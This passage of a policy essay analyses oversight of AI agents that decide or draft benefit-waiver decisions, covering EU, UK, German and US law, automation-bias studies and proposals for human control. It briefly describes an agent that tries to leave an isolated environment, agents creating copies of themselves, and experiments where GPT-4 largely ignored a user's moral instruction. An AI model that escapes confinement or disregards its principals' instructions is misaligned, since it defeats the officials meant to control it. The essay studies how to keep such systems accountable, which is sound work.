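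The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain to the woman how it reached the score. The bank could not have explained it either, because it generally did not know how the score was reached.

The same reasoning could make the agent's draft the decision in variant B, if officials approve nearly every draft. The department would then need a law authorising automated decisions, which it hoped to avoid by having officials sign. But the comparison is imperfect, because the court tied its concern to a situation with three parties. Here the department both runs the agent and signs the letter, so the claimant knows whom to ask. A court might simply consider whether the department's own decision is "solely" automated despite the official's approval. A high approval rate would not settle that, because even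 a careful official would approve nearly every draft if almost all of them were right.

*SCHUFA* also seems to conflict with the Banco Popular case, in which the same court treated an agency's scheme as preparatory because the Commission had to endorse it. The two rulings serve different purposes. In the bank case, the court was deciding which act investors could challenge. In *SCHUFA*, calling the score preparatory would have left the borrower without an explanation from anyone. An official's quick approval might therefore make the decision legally the department's own without taking it outside the rules on automated decisions.

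*Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus*, a presentation by the lawyer David Wagner for the German e-government network NEGZ, applies the ruling to language models in public administration. Wagner argues that the closer a model's output comes to the final act, the more likely it is to determine that act, and he classes a complete draft of an official notice as replacing the decision. His classification would cover even variant A. That seems too strict if the official actually studies the file.

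Wagner also describes an Austrian ruling on an algorithm that the public employment service developed to assess jobseekers but did not bring into regular use. The Federal Administrative Court considered the algorithm an aid to advisers, not a solely automated decision. The service's rules required advisers to meet the jobseeker, treat the algorithm's value as a second opinion, discuss it with the jobseeker and record any disagreement. They also provided for training on bias and for monitoring to detect advisers who routinely adopted the algorithm's values. The official in variant B never speaks to the claimant and has no first opinion to compare with the agent's.

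### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits. An agent that decides or drafts hardship waivers would very probably count as high-risk. The Act divides the oversight duties between the provider (here the supplier) and the deployer (here the department).

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

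- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the department to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The department must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help a claimant show how long an official had looked at her case.

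These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending regulation postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as access to essential services. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, that exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A department that installs an agent in November 2027 and does not change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before either article applied.

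Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. "Necessary support" could include enough time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a department might cite that freedom to defend its target of 200 drafts an hour. The legislature could have been more specific, as it was for some systems that identify people remotely by their bodily features. Article 14 forbids deployers of those systems to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

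Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. They also expect the duty to make overseers aware of the bias to be hard to enforce. In Variant B, for example, the supplier can show an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the department sets a pace that makes the warning useless.

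### The British regulator's draft guidance

British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March on automated decision-making, explains how the regulator interprets that phrase. A person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained in the system's logic, limits and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

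The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unreviewed, and designing the system does not count as involvement. Variant C would therefore be solely automated, however good the samples. Variant B probably would be too, because an official can hardly take a claimant's bank statements into account in 18 seconds. The criteria do not include reviewing time or penalties for disagreement, although the ICO says its list is not exhaustive.

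The guidance is not final. According to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the consultation closed on 29 May and a statutory code of practice is to follow. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

British law also gives departments a reason to exaggerate their officials' role. As Huq points out, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved. If an 18-second approval counted as meaningful, the claimant would lose those safeguards, such as the right to have a person intervene. She might be better off if the department admitted that the agent decides and applied the safeguards. The ICO accepts that choice in principle, telling employers in *Meaningful human involvement* that they may either involve people meaningfully or automate decisions and apply the safeguards.

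The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support". It cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, and 67% said they did so significantly. The survey shows that checking is common, but it does not show how many mistakes the checkers find.

### How people respond to machine advice

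Medical experiments give some of the clearest measurements of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified 20% correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

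Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial was small, and a diagnosis is easier to mark as right or wrong than a finding of undue hardship. But these doctors had been trained in AI and had far more than 18 seconds for each case.

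Studies of public decisions have less uniform results. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with 2,854 participants. In the first, participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They received a personnel officer's written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. Some participants learned that the number came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

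Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence that the 605 participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result, but participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this bias selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just made officials more alert to discrimination.

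These results are less reassuring about variant B than they may seem. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so people who relied too much on both equally would have shown no automation bias. Participants also had a second opinion, whereas the official in variant B has only the agent's draft unless there is time to open the file.

Through selective adherence, human review can introduce discrimination that the agent's drafts did not contain. It can also fail to remove discrimination that was already there. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending choices with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

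Reviewers sometimes catch mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers saw a risk score for each family. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but information from the call and the county's records gave them other reasons to doubt a score.

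Advice can also make little difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. They estimated that replacing the judge with the risk assessment or a language model would have made decisions worse, although the language model was much weaker than current ones.

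These studies suggest that reviewers do better with experience and with evidence of their own, and variant B leaves hardly any time to use either. The studies don't provide a single rate at which people follow bad advice, and none of them tested officials who approved 200 drafts an hour, so how many errors such officials would catch is unknown.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green's survey of 41 such policies, reached a harsher conclusion. Green argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The hotline study suggests that people can perform this oversight in some settings. But Green is right that the department should have to produce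 the evidence, because it chooses the pace and can measure the results. It could, for example, slip drafts with known errors into the queue and count how many its officials catch.

### Two hundred drafts an hour

Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts are wrong, meaning that experienced officials who studied the file would have decided differently. The official in variant B then receives 10 wrong drafts among the 200 drafts each hour, or 70 in a seven-hour day. The number that reach claimants depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the official notices and corrects.

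| Detection rate | Wrong letters per hour | Wrong letters per day | Share of all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 70 | 5% |
| 20% | 8 | 56 | 4% |
| 50% | 5 | 35 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 2 | 14 | 1% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.25% |

The least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would be in the 20% row, and the most experienced close to the 50% row. At 20%, one official sends out more than 12,000 wrong letters in a year of 220 working days. An official who spent 18 seconds on each draft would probably do no better than radiologists who had time to examine the image, although some errors in a draft, such as a wrong name, are much easier to see.

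A hurried official will sometimes change a correct draft for the worse, and the table leaves out such changes. If the official does this to 2% of the 190 correct drafts, that adds 3.8 errors an hour. An official who catches 20% of the wrong drafts removes only two errors an hour, so claimants would receive fewer wrong letters without the review. At that rate of mistaken changes, the official has to catch more than 38% of the wrong drafts for the review to reduce errors.

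An official who picked out ten suspicious drafts and spent three minutes on each file would use up half the hour and have under ten seconds for each of the other 190 drafts. The official would also have to choose those ten from the drafts alone, and a draft that leaves out the carer's room shows no sign that anything is missing.

Improving the agent reduces the number of errors but may also make officials worse at finding them. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, reports that people searching for objects on a screen missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a draft is a different task, but an official who has approved hundreds of correct drafts in a row has a similar reason to stop expecting a wrong one. If the agent's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the official would see two wrong drafts an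 hour. Claimants would still be better off overall, but the official would deserve less of the credit.

### Officials make mistakes too

Defenders of variant B can reply that officials working alone also get cases wrong. If officials misjudged 10% of hardship applications, an assumed figure, they would make 20 errors in 200 cases, whereas variant B leaves ten even if the approving official notices nothing. An official would also need about 14 working days to decide 200 cases at half an hour each, and delay harms claimants who are already short of money. A department should therefore judge variant B against its officials' actual error rate and backlog.

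This reply supports the accuracy of the decisions, but it does not show that the official made them. In the example, variant B beats the officials because the agent drafts well. The person who approves the drafts adds nothing to the result, so the same argument would justify removing that person, which would turn variant B into variant C. Anyone who defends sign-off this way has accepted that the agent decides.

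A detection rate covers only the ten wrong drafts, but the claim that officials keep their authority has to hold for all 200. In the 190 correct cases, claimants receive the outcome that an experienced official would have chosen, but no official has weighed the hardship or used the discretion that the word "may" confers. Even if a second program caught 95% of the wrong drafts before they reached the official, making the letters very accurate, the official would decide no more than before.

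The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An official who signs 1,400 letters a day is in that position. When the claimant complains, the department can cite the official's signature, although its own target left the official no time to read the claimant's file.

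Someone who values public decisions only for their results may not mind that nobody exercised discretion in the 190 correct cases. That view is consistent, but it supports asking parliament to authorise automated decisions openly. The claimant would then know that a machine had refused her waiver, and she could ask for an official with enough time to read her file.

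## What oversight of government AI agents has to secure

A claimant's right to ask for an official is of little use if the department no longer employs anyone who can decide a hardship case, or if nobody can find out what the agent did with her file. The department has to have both the staff and a way to trace the agent's actions in place before she needs them. The four legal traditions trace public power to different sources, but they lead to similar demands in the hardship case.

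| Tradition | Source of authority | Who must decide | Treatment of discretion | Required control | Verdict on variants A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | The people, through elections, appointments and statutes | An appointed office-holder, on the stricter view | An official must exercise it, though guidelines may settle typical cases | Ministers instruct and supervise, and the final say must be effective | A: lawful. B: formally sound, perhaps too little real control. C: fails on the stricter view, arguable for typical cases |
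| European Union | The treaties and Union legislation | The body that the legislation names | Bounded powers may pass to others, wide discretion may not | Officials can replace the outcome, and courts review it against set criteria | A: lawful. B: the body's own decision, open to attack for careless examination. C: needs clear legislation and officials who can change each outcome |
| American | Acts of Congress and the president's control of the executive | The agency, with properly appointed officers for significant powers | Congress may grant it broadly if it states a guiding principle | The agency approves outcomes, and senior officers can reverse them | A: lawful. B: probably constitutional, may breach the statute. C: possible, unless the statute requires a hearing |
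| Westminster | Acts of parliament that give powers to ministers | The minister, or an official acting as the minister | The decision-maker must consider the individual case | The minister answers to parliament, and courts review legality | A: lawful. B: the minister's decision, open to attack for lack of real consideration. C: probably unlawful without a statute |

Variant B is vulnerable in all four because the signature meets the formal rule, but 18 seconds is too short to serve the rule's purpose. Legislation could rescue variant C in most places, though perhaps not in Germany.

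### Six requirements

The clearest common requirement is a legal basis. A legislature, or a body it has clearly authorised, should permit the agent to decide this type of case. The law should specify which benefit the agent may decide on and whether it may refuse claims as well as grant them, so that the permission does not expand with each new model.

The department must also name an official who is responsible for the agent. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a responsible person needs both room to decide and something to lose. Someone with something to lose but no room to decide is only there to take the blame. The named official should therefore be able to refuse a new version of the model, slow the work down or withdraw the agent from a type of case, none of which the person approving 200 drafts an hour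 can do.

Officials need the power to instruct the agent and to stop it. They must be able to stop it even if it malfunctions and the supplier objects. Some of the technology exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Nvidia product that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine it if it tries to leave. But quarantining the agent would not cancel a deduction it had already scheduled for next month, so the department needs a separate way to find and reverse pending actions.

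Records must show why the agent made its decision, because courts review reasons and ministers have to account for mistakes. Besides the reasons in the agent's letter, the file should show which documents the agent opened, which instructions and model version it used, and what it did at each step. An investigator could then rerun the case with one fact changed, such as the carer's room, and see whether the result changes. This requires the same model version, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available for at least as long as claimants can appeal.

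An appeal must reach an official who can decide the case afresh within a fixed time, and the department should suspend recovery while the claimant waits. Otherwise she could win after months of deductions she could not afford.

The last requirement is the ability to return to human operation. No doctrine states it as a separate rule, but an official's power to withdraw the agent is of little use if nobody else can do its work. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a supplier could go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or exploit a government's dependence. They want public bodies to keep enough staff to absorb a crisis and preserve what the institution knows. For the benefits department, this means that officials decide some cases from start to finish every week to keep the skill.

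### What agents add to older automation

An older benefits program applied a formula to figures in a database, but an agent reaches its letter through many linked steps, from finding the payment history to judging the hardship. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of cases without an error, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects itself. Current agents often correct themselves, and many slips don't affect the outcome, so the share of wrong decisions could be far lower than 18%. But an early mistake can be hard to see later. If the agent misreads the rent, for example, everything it writes afterwards may still be logical. The department therefore has to test the steps as well as the final drafts.

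Agents can also act before anyone reviews the action. Tax programs have long sent bills without review, but an agent has a wider choice of actions. It might contact a landlord, close a request for documents or bring forward a deduction. The department can repay a deduction, but repayment won't restore a tenancy the claimant lost in the meantime. It makes sense to set the agent's permissions by how easily officials could undo each action. The agent could read, ask questions and draft freely, but it would have to wait to take money until an official had reviewed the deduction or the time for objecting had passed.

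A department may use several agents that instruct one another. One collects documents and summarises them for another, which judges hardship and tells a third to schedule deductions, all without an official writing any of the messages. The law on subdelegation limits how far the holder of a power may pass it on. Software needs a similar limit, so that no agent can give another more access than it has itself. Blycha and colleagues raise the harder problems of how to settle a conflict between agents and how to treat an agent that another agent has created, including a copy of itself. Naming an official for each agent would not solve these problems, because the harm may come from the agents' combined actions, so someone has to be responsible for the whole process.

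Finally, the supplier can change the model, whereas an older program behaved the same way until the department altered it. The department needs advance notice of an update, a right to refuse it, and time to run both versions on the same past files and compare the results case by case.

### Whether instructions control what a model decides

A minister's power to instruct an agent depends on the model following the instruction. Engel reports trolley tests in which Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral differed in how readily they followed instructions. The tests also compared the models' uninstructed choices with those of human participants on three dilemmas. In the bystander problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge problem, someone would have to push a heavy man off a bridge to stop the trolley. In the triage problem, saving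 five patients would cause the death of a sixth who would otherwise survive.

All four models were more willing than people to pull the lever. On the footbridge and triage problems, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three were quite willing. A department's choice of supplier could therefore affect the moral leaning of its AI agents, and the department's instructions might only partly correct that leaning.

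In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) collected more than 65,000 decisions from three OpenAI models on 41 such dilemmas. With no guidance, the models chose to sacrifice the smaller number in 64% of decisions, compared with an average of 52% for people. The human figures came partly from a website of trolley problems, so they do not represent any electorate. The table shows how often two of the models made that choice under each instruction.

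| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Human dignity forbids trading lives | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against the lives saved | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the instruction about dignity, while the newer o3-mini followed it. The older GPT-3.5 mostly refused to choose when told to balance the two principles. All three models are now obsolete, and the improvement from GPT-4 to o3-mini suggests that current models may follow instructions better. Engel and colleagues also point out that a legal user could not have learned of this behavior from the models' public documentation.

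The instruction to balance is the closest to the waiver statute, which requires someone to weigh a household's needs against public money, but it is also the hardest to test. No particular percentage would show that a model had balanced correctly, so o3-mini's 73% might mean that it ignored the instruction or that it tried to balance and came out near its usual answer. A department can get better evidence by giving the agent a more specific instruction, such as to treat a carer's room as an unavoidable cost, and rerunning several thousand old files. If the agent follows the instruction, waivers should rise among households with carers and stay about the same elsewhere.

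Trolley problems also have little in common with benefits work. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), laypeople, legal professionals and three AI models decided the same invented cases, in which applying a rule conflicted with doing justice to the individual. A benefits department could use the same design, with its own hardship officials as the comparison group.

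How a department presents its rules may matter more than how firmly it states them. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026), seven models predicted how the European Court of Human Rights had decided 13 cases on freedom of assembly. Given only a sketch of the facts, the models were right 73% of the time. Adding the court's legal test to the prompt raised accuracy by two percentage points, which could be chance. Giving the models relevant passages from the court's guide raised it by seven points. Turning those passages and a map of the legal concepts into an outline for the particular case raised it by almost 23 points.

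Thirteen cases is a small sample, and five of the models could have seen the judgments in training. Some results were also worse than the average suggests. One version of GPT-5 got about 11 of the 13 cases right with no help, but only 7 when it was given the passages from the guide. If this carries over to benefits, a circular that restates the meaning of "undue hardship" could change very little, and adding more guidance could even do harm. In the most effective method, another language model wrote the outline, so officials would have to check that model's work too.

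### Four proposals for keeping control

Schmitz and Bryson rely mainly on institutional design. Their Moral Agency Framework requires clear human lines of accountability, outputs that people can verify, and the use of AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of legislation nor the state's long-term stability. Every system and supplier should fall under an official who ultimately answers to elected politicians. They argue that verification will remain feasible as long as people can read the laws that go into a bureaucracy and the decisions that come out.

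That is true of their example, a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents, because a reader can compare the documents. The point is less helpful in a hardship case. Anyone can read the agent's letter, but an official can verify it only by judging the hardship again, which takes half an hour. Schmitz and Bryson are more persuasive about a loss that verification would miss. Officials have different moral outlooks, so they correct one another and sometimes question an order. A department that replaces them with one model loses that variety, even if each letter is defensible.

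Caputo (2025) draws on American administrative law in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*. He suggests giving AI systems limited tasks with clear guiding principles, keeping some decisions for people, requiring reasons and letting the public take part. His examples concern the governance of AI itself. For instance, a system might work out how capable a new model must be before its developer has to test it for dangers, and an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold.

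Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it applies imperfectly to benefits. Procedures discipline human agencies partly because officials dislike losing in court, an incentive missing for an AI agent that can write reasons for either outcome. Caputo recognises that agencies are legally supposed to give their true reasons, and hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning will reveal its true reasons more reliably than courts can uncover those of officials. A department that only rents access to a model would depend on the supplier for much of that inspection.

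Blycha and colleagues focus on the moment an agent acts. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that someone authorised an agent to use a system, but not what legal authority it acts under or who answers for it. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would list each agent in a registry that links it to a legal person. Machine-readable legal terms would be attached to the agent, software would check each action against them, and revoking the registration would end the agent's authority.

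This would work well for a term such as "make no deduction within 14 days of a refusal", which software can check against a calendar. Checking whether a refusal complies with the word "undue" would require interpreting the word again, so the department would have moved the discretion into the checking software. The scheme also needs legislation and a registry that other organisations recognise. Blycha and colleagues list its legislative basis and empirical validation among the open questions.

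Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), a group based at Georgetown University, would have most oversight happen after agencies issue decisions. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, they doubt that a human in the loop or an individual appeal can control automated systems. They want agencies to publish monthly approval rates for different groups, and experts to re-decide a share of cases without seeing the system's answer. Agencies would assess most appeals together to find patterns. When a pattern revealed an error, the agency would have to reopen every affected case and reverse wrongful refusals without waiting for people to complain.

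This is the best of the four answers to a department that wrongly refuses 3,000 carers, because it would reach those who never appealed. But monthly figures reveal a problem only if the department counts the affected group separately, and few departments would have a category for households with a carer's room. A claimant with unusual circumstances also gains little from a pooled appeal. Under the proposal she could speak to a trained representative, who could explain the process and flag her case but could not change the decision. Cohen and colleagues would also instruct systems to favour applicants in doubtful cases. That may be good policy, but it would use more public money to reduce hardship, so the legislature should decide.

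Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity that would watch for misuse of government systems and data. It could read agencies' systems but not change them, would have no direct access to citizens' personal data, and could report wrongdoing but not block it. They fear that a stronger watchdog could obstruct legitimate work, but they also argue that disclosure alone is inadequate and that oversight needs consequences. Robodebt supports the second argument, since its officials carried on despite repeated warnings.

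### American guidance and the British register

Governments have adopted some of these controls. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and systems that decide on important benefits are presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. They had to stop using systems that did not comply, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. In a companion memorandum, M-25-22, the office told agencies to avoid becoming dependent on a single supplier.

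These practices cover much of what the hardship case requires. They almost certainly apply to variant B, because a draft that an official approves in 18 seconds is surely a principal basis for the decision. But the memorandum qualifies several duties with phrases such as "when practicable" and "when appropriate", and it gives agencies no new power to let a machine decide. Because it is an instruction within the executive branch, a later administration can withdraw it, as this one replaced its predecessor's guidance.

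Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is meant to inform the public about the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. Public bodies use its template to record what a tool does, who is responsible for it, who supplied it, what data it uses, how it affects decisions and how people can appeal. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than statute. Departments were slow to comply, and in March 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had been published.

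A good register entry would let a member of parliament ask the minister about the agent by name. The claimant would not learn from it that the agent had handled her case, and it would not give anyone the power to correct or stop the agent. A register is most useful to people who already have such powers and need to know where to use them.

### Whether the controls use up the savings

Departments mostly buy agents to save time and money. If officials must study refusals, audit samples, test updates and stay ready to take over, a minister may reasonably ask what the agent is for. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave operating costs aside. Schmitz and Bryson argue that public bodies are usually inefficient enough that they can improve their performance without sacrificing accountability. That is plausible for searching files and keeping records, but the controls also require hours of human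 judgement, which the department hoped to save.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a hardship waiver each year, and the law allows an AI agent to grant waivers but not to refuse them. The agent grants 60,000 and passes the other 40,000 to officials, who spend half an hour on each. Officials also re-decide 5% of the granted cases without seeing the agent's decision.

| Arrangement | Official hours a year |
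|---|---|
| Variant A: officials study every file | 50,000 |
| Variant B: officials approve 200 drafts an hour | 500 |
| Agent grants, officials decide the rest and audit 5% of grants | 21,500 |

The controlled arrangement takes 43 times as many hours as variant B, but 57% fewer than variant A. Most successful applicants would also get their answer at once. The saving depends heavily on how many claims plainly deserve a waiver. If the agent could grant only 10,000, officials would need 45,250 hours, and the department would save less than a tenth of the hours variant A takes.

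The same officials would take over if the work had to return to humans. About 14 people would supply the 21,500 hours, at 1,540 working hours a year each. If the agent stopped for a month, they could decide roughly 3,600 of the 8,300 applications that arrived. The rest would have to wait, which claimants could bear if the department suspended recovery in the meantime.

Variant B's much larger saving is overstated, because the department pays later for errors that nobody caught. Robodebt cost more to run and unwind than it saved. But the objection holds for small programmes. Testing, record-keeping and supervising the supplier cost much the same whether the agent handles 2,000 applications or 100,000. One official could decide 2,000 applications in about eight months, so a department with that few should probably have the agent fetch the documents and the official make the decisions.
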